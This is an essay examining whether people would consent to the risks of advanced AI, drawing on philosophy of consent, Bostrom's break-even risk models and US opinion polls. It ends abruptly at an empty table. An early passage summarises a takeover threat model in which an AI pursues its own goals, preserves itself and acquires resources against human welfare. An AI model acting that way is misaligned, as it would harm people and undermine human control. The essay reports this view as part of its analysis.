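# Polls as a test of the claim that people would consent to the risks of AI development

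## What does it mean to say that people would consent to AI risk, and why would a poll matter?

The debate over consent to AI risk is about whether the people whom advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might harm have agreed to the risk, or would agree if asked. It is partly a question for moral philosophy, where writers have long argued over what consent can justify, and partly one for opinion research. Some defences of AI development rely on the claim that people would consent. Pollsters, mostly in the United States, repeatedly find majorities in favour of slowing or regulating the technology. Whether those majorities count against the defence depends on what "would consent" means.

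The danger is a catastrophe for a whole society or the whole species, rather than the everyday harms of a faulty product. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that engineers can in principle build a machine vastly better than any human at the skills that matter for taking over the world, and that they may do so fairly soon. On this account, unless they ensure that its goals fit human values, the machine may develop other goals and put those ahead of human welfare. Nearly any final goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, which could bring it into conflict with people. Häggström grants that the timing is much more open to dispute than the possibility. A reader who doubts all of this can still follow the argument about consent, which requires only a chance of catastrophe too large to ignore.

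Critics say that developers impose this risk on others, because the few people who decide to take it are a tiny fraction of those who would suffer from it. Häggström compares the situation to a taxi ride. The driver reaches a canal bridge as it starts to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Häggström writes that by August 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked "very few or perhaps none" of the other eight billion people for permission. Häggström admits that the comparison is loose, because a new AI model might do far more good than saving five minutes, and nobody has a reliable probability to replace the 1%. He thinks that even with these differences Altman has a greater duty of restraint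 than the driver, though the larger benefit seems to be a reason for less restraint.

In medicine, informed consent gives each patient the right to refuse. If eight billion people each held that right over a technology, a single refusal would stop it, and Häggström accepts that such a rule would have stopped the progress that made societies rich. Any weaker rule exposes some people to risk without their consent, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks it wrong to call such a rule informed consent. Häggström instead wants people to decide collectively, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters know the subject. He could find neither condition met in 2025. It therefore makes sense to read "people would accept this risk" as a claim about most people, which a poll can at least provide some evidence about.

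### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

A hospital patient who needs a blood transfusion gives actual consent if she says yes or signs a form. If she says nothing but rolls up her sleeve and holds out her arm, her consent is tacit, because everyone in the room understands what the act means. If she arrives unconscious, she has agreed to nothing, but most people think the doctors may go ahead because she would have agreed had she been awake. This is hypothetical consent, meaning consent that people have not given but that someone claims they would give under stated conditions.

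Hardly anyone has actually consented to the risks of AI. Many people use chatbots, but doing so does not obviously signal tacit consent to a chance of extinction, and avoiding them gives no protection. That leaves hypothetical consent, which philosophers have long suspected makes no moral difference.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out two grounds for the suspicion. One is that consent is a power, and a power has its effects only when somebody uses it. Water that would have been there under other conditions quenches nobody's thirst, and in the same way a yes that someone would have given looks like no consent at all. The other ground emerges when we ask why the patient would have agreed. She wants to go on living, she fears death, she cares about certain people and projects. Those reasons seem enough to justify the transfusion directly. Enoch puts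 the point as a short argument:

1. The treatment is permissible in virtue of the patient's hypothetical consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons.
3. If one thing holds in virtue of a second, and the second in virtue of a third, then the first holds in virtue of the third.
4. So the treatment is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons, and the hypothetical consent drops out of the justification.

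Enoch accepts the argument as far as the first half of step 4 and resists the rest. The patient might have agreed out of fear of death, obedience to doctors, a sense of duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in all these cases, and only because she would have agreed, then her agreement matters whatever her motive. He adds a qualification that is very relevant to AI. The reply is plausible when the condition is "had she been conscious" or "had he been well informed", but less plausible when it is "had he been rational". Asking what a rational person would agree to may already be asking about the reasons, in which case the person's own answer adds little.

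A second patient shows what hypothetical consent can add. She too is unconscious and would benefit just as much from the blood, but she is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it. Enoch is quite sure there is a moral difference between the two women, though unsure whether it is large enough to forbid the treatment. Since their interests are the same by stipulation, the difference lies in what each would say, given her commitments. Likewise, a defender of AI who appeals to hypothetical consent is making a claim about what particular people are like, not only about risks and benefits, and a survey can supply facts of that sort.

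According to Enoch, even if it is true that people would consent to something, their hypothetical consent can serve only one of the two concerns behind our interest in consent. It can serve nonalienation, which means living in line with one's own deep commitments, but not sovereignty, which roughly means having the final say over one's own affairs. The same limit applies to a favourable poll. Respondents who tell an interviewer that they would take a gamble haven't authorised anyone to take it for them, so their answers are only evidence about whether they would consent.

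### Four versions of the claim

The sentence "people would accept this risk" can mean four different things, depending on which people the speaker has in mind and under what conditions they would accept it.

| Version | The sentence is true if | What an ordinary poll provides |
|---|---|---|
| Present-opinion claim | people as they now are would say yes if asked | direct evidence |
| Informed-opinion claim | the same people would say yes if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think | indirect evidence |
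| Ideal-agent claim | fully informed and fully rational versions of these people would say yes | weak indirect evidence at best |
| Ought-to-consent claim | people would be wrong to refuse, whatever they would in fact say | no evidence |

Suppose that 30% of adults in a country would consent to the risks of AI development today, and that 60% would after a week of briefings and discussion. If the claim is that most people there would consent, the present-opinion version is false and the informed-opinion version is true. Suppose also that half of those who changed their minds did so through a mistake in reasoning about probabilities, which a perfectly rational version of them would not make. Then only 45% would consent if they were perfectly rational, so the ideal-agent version is false. These figures don't show whether the people who refuse are making a moral mistake.

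The present-opinion claim is the easiest to test, because it is about what people would say if asked, and a pollster can ask them. But a poll is direct evidence only if the question is about accepting the risk. A person could sensibly say yes to both "Should the government regulate AI?" and "Would you accept this risk?", so support for regulation does not by itself show that people would refuse the risk.

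For the informed-opinion claim, that people would consent if they knew the relevant facts, an ordinary poll shows only what they think before learning them. Enoch describes a case with the same structure. A man is about to step onto a bridge that he does not know is unstable, and a bystander who shares no language with him holds him back. The man objects, but he would agree to being held back if he knew about the bridge. The example is persuasive because no one disputes the missing fact and we can safely assume that the man does not want to fall. The missing facts about AI include the probability of catastrophe, on which experts disagree. A pollster who informs respondents before asking them comes closer to measuring informed opinion, but must first decide what counts as information.

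Defenders of the ideal-agent claim rely on idealization, which replaces what people say with what they would say if their ignorance, error or bias were corrected. Pollsters cannot interview these idealized people, but polls may still help a little by revealing values they would presumably keep, such as how much people care about longer lives compared with the survival of the species. The more the idealized person differs from the respondent, though, the less the respondent's answer counts, and Enoch's doubt about "had he been rational" applies fully here.

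The ought-to-consent claim does not predict anybody's answer, so a majority refusal in a poll would clearly count against the present-opinion claim but not, by itself, against this one. The political philosopher David Estlund has defended a related idea, "normative consent". Enoch thinks that version is especially open to the objection that the underlying reasons provide all the justification. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares developing AI far beyond human ability to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and someone might arrive at the ought-to-consent claim from that analogy.

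All four versions are also vague about what "this risk" means. The taxi driver's passengers know that they face a 1% chance of death. People differ in their acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for the benefits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, puts his own at 2% for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If each release carries a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases is about 49%. Accepting the risk of one release is therefore very different from accepting the risk of the whole series, and a survey question has to make clear which one it is about.

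### How to read a poll

A poll uses the answers of a sample to estimate those of a population. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, as when a pollster draws addresses at random from a national list. An opt-in panel is made up of people who volunteer to take surveys, usually online and often for a small reward. It is cheaper, but volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways that nobody has measured. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 18% of 112 studies of AI opinion used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments. Its database covers 2014 to 2023 and consists overwhelmingly of academic papers, so the figures describe that literature better than they describe the polls that reach the news.

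Opt-in panels also attract careless or dishonest respondents. Dreksler and colleagues cite Pew Research Center research which found that 4 to 7% of respondents from such sources gave bogus answers, and that these answers leaned systematically towards the positive. This hardly matters when a result is lopsided, but it could matter a good deal when a pollster is trying to measure a small minority who would accept a high risk.

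Pollsters usually correct an unbalanced sample by weighting the responses. If women are 60% of the respondents but 50% of the population, the pollster counts each woman's answer as 0.83 of a response and each man's as 1.25. This corrects only for the traits used to set the weights. If people who join online panels are unusually comfortable with technology, weighting by sex and age will not remove that bias.

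The margin of error measures how far chance alone may have pushed a result from the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the margin at the customary 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. This means that if a pollster repeated the survey many times and calculated the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. For a subgroup of 250 people, the margin doubles to about 6 points, so a modest gap between Republicans and Democrats, for example, may be due to chance. The margin of error covers only sampling chance, so surveying 100,000 people would make it tiny but wouldn't fix a badly worded question.

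The form of the question also affects the result. In an agree/disagree item, respondents see one statement, such as "AI companies should slow down", and say whether they agree. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which inflates support for it. In a forced-choice item, respondents choose which of two or more positions comes closest to their own. This removes the pull towards agreement, but the result depends on which rival positions the pollster wrote. To measure how much wording matters, researchers run a split-sample experiment. They give different versions of the question to random groups, so that they can attribute differences in the answers to the wording.

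Either format can hide people who are undecided or in between. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 British survey in which 43% of adults thought the risks and benefits of AI were equal, 28% saw more risks, and 14% saw more benefits. Reporting only the last two figures would show pessimists outnumbering optimists by two to one but leave out the largest group. A question without the "equal" option would have pushed that group to one side or the other.

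People will also answer questions about things they know nothing about. The polling firm Ipsos regularly adds an invented politician to its lists, and in 2022 it found that 12% of respondents claimed to know at least "a fair amount" about this person. Researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer made up on the spot by someone who has no opinion. The standard precaution is to offer a "don't know" option, but only 11% of the survey questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used did so. When a pollster leaves the option out, people with no view of AI risk answer yes or no, and nobody can tell afterwards how many did.

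## Who argues that people would accept the risk, and on what grounds?

People who accepted the risks of AI would presumably do so because they expected to gain from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom works out how large that gain might be in a 2026 working paper on when it would be best to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people alive today. He does not claim that those people would agree, and anyone using his argument to show that they would agree would need to add a premise about how people choose.

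### The surgery argument

Bostrom compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with advanced heart disease deciding whether to have a bypass operation. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some critics use, because people who don't build superintelligence still die of disease, old age and other causes, at a rate of about 170,000 a day. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. She might die on the table, but if she survives she gains many years in better health. Whether she should have the operation, and when, depends on such things as her tolerance for risk and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

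His simplest model puts numbers on this. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would produce medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. Suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching then gives people more expected years than never launching if

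(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing proved harder to treat than expected, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also allows for the quality of those years. If life after superintelligence were twice as good as life now, the 60 years would count as 120, and the break-even risk would rise to 67%.

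All these figures are based on what Bostrom calls a person-affecting perspective, which includes only the interests of people who already exist. The model counts the end of humanity as about eight billion individual deaths and adds nothing for the loss of later generations. Bostrom deliberately leaves those generations for future work.

### Caution, impatience and delay

The simple model also treats a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as one of 40, but most people probably don't see it that way. Ten extra years seem to matter more to someone who would otherwise live to 30 than to someone who would otherwise live to 1,390. Economists call it concave utility when each additional year is worth a little less than the one before.

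Bostrom illustrates the point with a coin flip that either doubles your remaining lifespan or kills you at once. In the simple model this is an even bet, because for someone with 40 years left, a 50% chance of 80 years is worth the same as 40 years for certain. But he says that few people would take it, and that people might refuse even if winning also came with $10,000 or an extra year of life.

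To allow for this, he uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a life grows with its length raised to the power 0.74. Doubling a life then makes it about 1.67 times as good, so a person with these preferences would turn down the coin flip. But the same person would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for a doubled lifespan. It seems unlikely that most people would take that bet, and a survey could test this.

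Discounting makes a bigger difference. A person who discounts at 3% a year values a benefit about 3% less for each year she must wait for it, apart from the chance that she won't live to see it. For her, 1,400 expected years of life have a present value of only about 33 years, and 40 expected years about 18, so the break-even risk falls to 44%. The table uses Bostrom's formulas to compare launching immediately with never launching.

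| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Other assumptions | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | none | 97% |
| 1,400 years | concave utility | 93% |
| 1,400 years | 3% discounting | 44% |
| 1,400 years | 3% discounting, life twice as good | 72% |
| 1,400 years | 3% discounting, concave utility | 35% |
| 60 years | none | 33% |
| 60 years | life twice as good | 67% |

Anyone who quotes only the 97% figure is quoting the top of a wide range. Even the bottom of the range, about one in three, is far above the risks people knowingly take for most other benefits.

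A patient can also postpone her operation, and much of Bostrom's paper is about how long humanity should wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, but some people die in the meantime. In his basic timing model, people die at a rate of 1/40 a year until the launch, while safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

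(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the death rate after it, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Beyond that point, another year of waiting costs more expected life than it saves.

Suppose that the risk of launching superintelligence is 50% today and falls by 5% of its current level each year. Launching immediately gives 700 expected years of life, against 40 for never launching. Waiting about nine years gives 774, because the risk has by then fallen to 32%. With 3% discounting, the best wait is about 15 years, when the risk is 23%. So a person who would accept a 50% risk if the only alternative were never having superintelligence might still have a good reason to refuse a launch today.

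In Bostrom's later models, safety work progresses at different speeds, and he expects researchers to learn fastest once they can test the finished system. In many of his scenarios it is therefore best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before using the system widely. When he adds safety tests to the models, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than to set a date in advance. Anyone who agreed to that rule would be accepting a much more cautious plan than an immediate launch, provided that developers followed it.

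The best time to launch also differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so self-interest favours an earlier date for them than for the young and comfortable. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with five years left would break even at an 80% risk of death, and someone with 60 years left at 25%. Even if everybody cared only about living longer, a 50% risk would be worth taking for the first person but not for the second, so the claim that people would accept it would be true only of some.

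### From a good bet to consent

Bostrom's conclusion is about prudential interest, meaning what would be good for people by their own lights as individuals who want long and pleasant lives. Consent is about what they would agree to. To get from one to the other, a defender of AI development has to argue roughly as follows:

1. At the actual level of risk, launching superintelligence would raise people's expected years of good life.
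2. People would accept any gamble that raises their expected years of good life.
3. So people would accept the risk of launching superintelligence.

Bostrom argues for the first step only on certain assumptions, and his paper doesn't include the second. The second step could mean four things. It could be a prediction about how people choose now (the present-opinion claim), which the coin flip suggests is false. It could mean that people would choose this way once they understood the numbers (the informed-opinion claim). It could be about what perfectly rational people would do (the ideal-agent claim), although someone can rationally care about more than the length and quality of her own life. Or it could mean that people ought to accept such gambles (the ought-to-consent claim), which is not a prediction.

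Bostrom cautions that the calculations do not by themselves imply any particular policy, and he notes that people's stated preferences need not match their interests. He also cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up in return for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who were to make decisions on the patients' behalf systematically underestimated this reluctance. Bostrom uses the study to argue that old people still place a high value on staying alive. But these decision-makers were each guessing about only one patient, so their errors are also a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know what eight billion strangers would accept.

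When Bostrom published the paper online, some readers took it to mean that a 97% risk of extinction would be acceptable. He replied that the simple model was not meant to show this, and that it would be highly misleading to say it did. It showed only that, under the stated assumptions, launching superintelligence would increase life expectancy at any risk up to 97%. He added that the paper went on to more complicated models because the simple one ignored many important factors.

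One of these readers raised a different case. Bostrom writes in his paper that the risk figure can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than a scheme that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the survivors 1,400 years each. The reader thought that nearly everyone would find the scheme horrifying, even though anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because it leaves some people alive to carry on. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to distinguish killing a random part of the population from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the two were equal on some measure of their consequences. He added that the scheme would produce very unequal outcomes, which some people mind even when everyone starts with the same chance.

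These are reasonable replies, but they make the second step of the consent argument harder to defend. If people can reasonably care about who does the killing and how evenly the benefits are shared, then they don't judge gambles by their own life expectancy alone. Other readers complained that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes and leaves the decision to a planner. They said people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thought concern for children was a reason to go more slowly, but concern for ageing parents was a reason to go faster.

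He was less convinced that ordinary people care deeply about the distant future, since governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic seems to be right, because a voter who wouldn't pay much tax to help people in the year 2500 may still be horrified at the thought that no one will be alive then.

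Even a modest concern for future generations can greatly reduce the risk a person would accept. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its level each year. A purely self-interested person would want to launch after nine years, at a risk of 32%. If she were willing to give up a tenth of her life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, she could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16%. Estimating the risk people would accept therefore requires knowing how much they care about humanity's survival as well as their own, which cannot be worked out from Bostrom's model.

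### Häggström's objections and the 2% threshold

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to the paper, Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being but leaves out most of their preferences, such as Häggström's own concern for future generations. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts that the answer would be 95%, 20%, or even 1%, and thinks the person would most likely find the question absurd.

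Häggström offers no survey to support this guess. A bewildered reaction also wouldn't show what risk the person would accept after thinking about it. But the guess is a useful challenge to the claim about present opinion, because it involves a question that a pollster could ask.

Häggström expects a defender of Bostrom's paper to reply that people are confused about what they want, and that their true preferences are closer to Bostrom's model. That would be idealization, which he calls a kind of paternalism. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he does object to offering people radically longer lives at the cost of a 95% chance that everyone dies. Some of Bostrom's settings do favor an immediate launch at that level of risk.

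His other complaint is that Bostrom can disown the practical message when someone challenges it, by saying that he was only exploring one moral perspective. This is partly unfair, because Bostrom states the limits of the analysis in the paper and told his online readers that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, all things considered. But he opens the abstract with the surgery comparison and repeats it in the conclusion without that qualification, so readers in a hurry will probably remember the comparison and forget the limits.

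Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, an omission he thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". The charge seems too harsh for a paper about what is in people's interests, but the omission matters if someone uses the paper to justify going ahead. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Even good evidence that people *would* consent would not meet this demand, because he asks for their actual consent.

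In his 2025 paper, Häggström gives a reason for wanting consent that doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. Even if the AI companies succeed, he expects AI to wreak havoc in every part of the labour market and to transform society, and people might reasonably want a say in that too. Showing that the risk of catastrophe is tiny would therefore answer only part of his objection.

The same paper discusses Aaronson's threshold for acceptable risk, 2%, which is much lower than any of Bostrom's. Aaronson calls it his "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil. Häggström says that some people may find even this figure shockingly high. Aaronson argues that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a 2% risk.

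Ordinary differences in caution cannot explain the gap between 2% and 97%. In Bostrom's simple model, a 2% risk would be worth taking to gain only ten months of life expectancy. So a person who would accept 2% and no more either expects very little from superintelligence or is considering something other than her own remaining years. Aaronson's argument concerns the survival of the species, which suggests that the second explanation applies to him. The two figures are answers to different questions, and anyone who claims that "people would accept the risk" has to specify whether those people are considering their own remaining years or the survival of the species.

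Häggström declines to name an acceptable level of risk of his own, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He argues that even tiny probabilities deserve attention, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't claim that this calculation settles the matter, because philosophers disagree about how to weigh very small chances of enormous losses. But he insists that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

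If risks add up from one release to the next, as he warns, a 2% threshold is stricter than it looks. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, developers would have to hold each release to about 0.06%, or roughly one in 1,700.

### The claim that nobody has agreed

Some people say that the public has already consented by using AI products. Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, responds to this argument in *Objection 1* (Samuel, 2024). ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months of its launch, and she agrees that many of them liked it. But she argues that consent has to be informed and free. She says that many users know little about the drawbacks of these systems, such as the energy they consume, and that some use them only because they fear falling behind at work. She compares this to social media, citing a survey in which many young people wished the platforms had never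 been invented but felt pressure to be on them.

Samuel's comparison shows why use is poor evidence of approval, though her word "coerces" may be too strong for such pressure. A person can sensibly join a platform because everyone else has, while wishing that nobody had. Similarly, an office worker might use a chatbot every day but vote to ban it if she could be sure that her colleagues would lose it too.

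Samuel's other reply matters more for the risk of catastrophe. She distinguishes narrow AI, which people build for a specific task such as translation, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a general-purpose reasoning machine that surpasses humans. People who welcome the first have not agreed to the second. A chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it can do many things without surpassing humans at all of them. But her point doesn't depend on the exact boundary, because people can pay for today's product without agreeing to whatever the company plans to build next.

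Leaders of AI companies have said that the public should have a voice. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a fiercely critical opinion piece, collects several of their statements. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that "we have to work within the democratic process", even though it will be slow and messy. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he were not involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig reports that OpenAI never created such a board and accuses Altman of lying, although an abandoned plan is not necessarily a lie. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, has written that the rest of the world will want a vote on the technology and deserves one. He urges people in the industry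 to spend more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders.

These statements support asking the public, but they contain no prediction of the answer and no claim that people would accept a particular chance of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a different case in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Häggström, Amodei describes the dangers at length but insists that pushing forward with more capable systems is the only way to go. If that were true, asking for consent would have little point, because refusal would not be a real option. Samuel disputes the general idea that nobody can stop a technology. She points out that scientists agreed to suspend certain genetic experiments in the 1970s, and that we are still not cloning humans. Her examples show that restraint is possible, though human cloning never promised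 anything like the profits or military uses of AI.

Truthdig goes further than Samuel and asserts that the public would probably end the whole project if given a vote. Its evidence is mostly about workers' opinions of AI and general unease about AI in daily life. A person could dislike AI-written articles and still accept some risk for a cure for cancer, so this evidence does not show how people would vote on superintelligence. The piece also reports that Amodei puts the chance that the technology kills everyone at 25%, and that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, puts it at 20%. Both figures are at least ten times Aaronson's threshold but below every break-even figure the table lists from Bostrom's model. Whether people would accept a risk of that size therefore depends on what they care about, which pollsters could ask them.

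Some campaigners want to make public support a condition of building superintelligence. In HITRECORD's *Why would you want to build an AI that’s smarter than humans?*, one of the first signatories of a petition called the Statement on Superintelligence summarizes it as a demand that nobody build superintelligence until "we can prove it's safe" and "the public actually wants it". By this account, developers bear the burden of proof. They couldn't meet the second condition by arguing that people would want superintelligence if they were better informed or more rational, because it concerns what the actual public wants.

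Samuel doesn't expect voters to settle the technical details of AI policy. She quotes Daniel Colson, who runs the nonprofit AI Policy Institute and thinks voters are the right people to ask about the direction they want society to take, but not about how to get there. On this view, pollsters could legitimately ask whether certain kinds of AI should exist at all. Samuel writes that most Americans have already said in polls that they don't want AGI.

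## What do polls find about slowing, pausing and regulating AI?

Few pollsters ask Americans directly whether AGI should exist. Most ask milder questions, such as whether AI is moving too fast or whether the government should do more to regulate it. Some ask about pausing development, and a few ask whether anyone should build highly capable AI before it is controllable. A person can answer these questions differently without contradicting herself, so understanding a headline about a poll requires knowing which question it asked.

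### Pace

About two in three American adults think AI is moving too fast, and few think it is moving too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% thought it was moving too fast, 2% too slowly and 19% at about the right pace, while 16% weren't sure. In YouGov polls for *The Economist*, 71% said "too fast" in early May, and 65% said so three weeks later in answer to a similar question. In a late September poll by the Associated Press (AP) and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said "too fast" (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

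AP-NORC recruits its panel by probability sampling and YouGov pays volunteers, yet their results were within a few points of each other, so the habits of people who join survey panels probably don't explain this result. Majorities in both parties agree, though in the AP-NORC poll the majority was larger among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%). The pattern by age differed between polls. In the early May poll, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to say "too fast", at 79%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). By September, AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

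A poll question about the pace of AI development doesn't show why people object to that pace. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver AP interviewed for its story on the September poll, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines turn on people. Either worry could lead someone to answer "too fast". In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

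In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of adults said in March that AI was moving faster than they had expected. That answer doesn't show that they object to the pace, since an investor enthusiastic about AI could give it too. Gallup, working with Bentley University, asked about AI's overall effect rather than its speed. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% say that AI does more harm than good, 9% say the reverse, and 52% see equal amounts of each.

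In a March 2026 poll by Ipsos, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, but 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. Both figures come from *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo by the campaign group Public Citizen. The answers are consistent if people want AI development to slow down but don't expect it to.

Two polls from 2025 made people choose between speed and care. Axios' *Americans to business* reports a survey by the Harris polling firm in which 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted speed, even if that led to mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred a rapid one to stay ahead of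 countries like China. Both polls gave people a reason to want speed, which a plain question about pace does not, and most people still chose caution.

### Rules

Support for regulation is just as broad. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, and 13% said it was doing enough. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, from about the same time, 65% said the government had done too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much.

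Polls from October 2026 give similar results. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, in which two-thirds thought the federal government was doing too little. In Georgia, nearly seven in ten likely voters wanted the government to do more rather than leave companies to regulate themselves, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026).

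People who like AI often want rules for it too. A 60-year-old Republican from Georgia jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend and uses it to help plan a trip abroad, but she thinks both the government and the companies should be accountable for AI. Annenberg's figures suggest she is not unusual. Among people who expect AI's impact on the country to be very positive, 43% say the government has done too little.

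Most people also support AI safety rules when the question says the rules might slow development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were against. Public Citizen cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Voters also chose mandatory standards over each alternative in the forced-choice questions of AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

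The public doesn't have much confidence in the people who would write or follow these rules. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Quinnipiac found in September that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. So people who want more regulation haven't necessarily agreed to let officials decide how much risk is acceptable.

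### Pauses and refusals

Support for a pause varies more from poll to poll. In the summer of 2025, the survey firm Verasight asked about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until stronger regulations were in place. According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% were in favour, 16% were against and 17% weren't sure. Strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents by 36% to 5%.

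The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, got a similar result that year. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports 64% support for an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. In its slides on the same survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) also reports that nearly three-quarters of adults support slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both policies. Someone can consistently want a pause now and slow progress afterwards, but many respondents may simply have been expressing caution.

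Two polls in September 2026 found less support for a pause. Public First, polling for *Politico*, asked people to choose between pausing and continuing AI development. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while another 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers another poll from that month, also describes Americans as wanting to slow AI but not stop it.

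The Future of Life Institute also asked about "expert-level" AI and, separately, "superhuman" AI. For expert-level AI, Public Citizen reports that 17% said nobody should ever develop it, 40% wanted a halt until developers prove it controllable and safe, and 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Public Citizen combines the first two groups to say that 57% reject developing such AI under current conditions. But most of that 57% wanted a halt only until developers prove the AI controllable and safe, so the memo's opening claim that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment" is stronger than this evidence supports.

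The table sets out the main results.

| What the question measures | Pollster and sponsor | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
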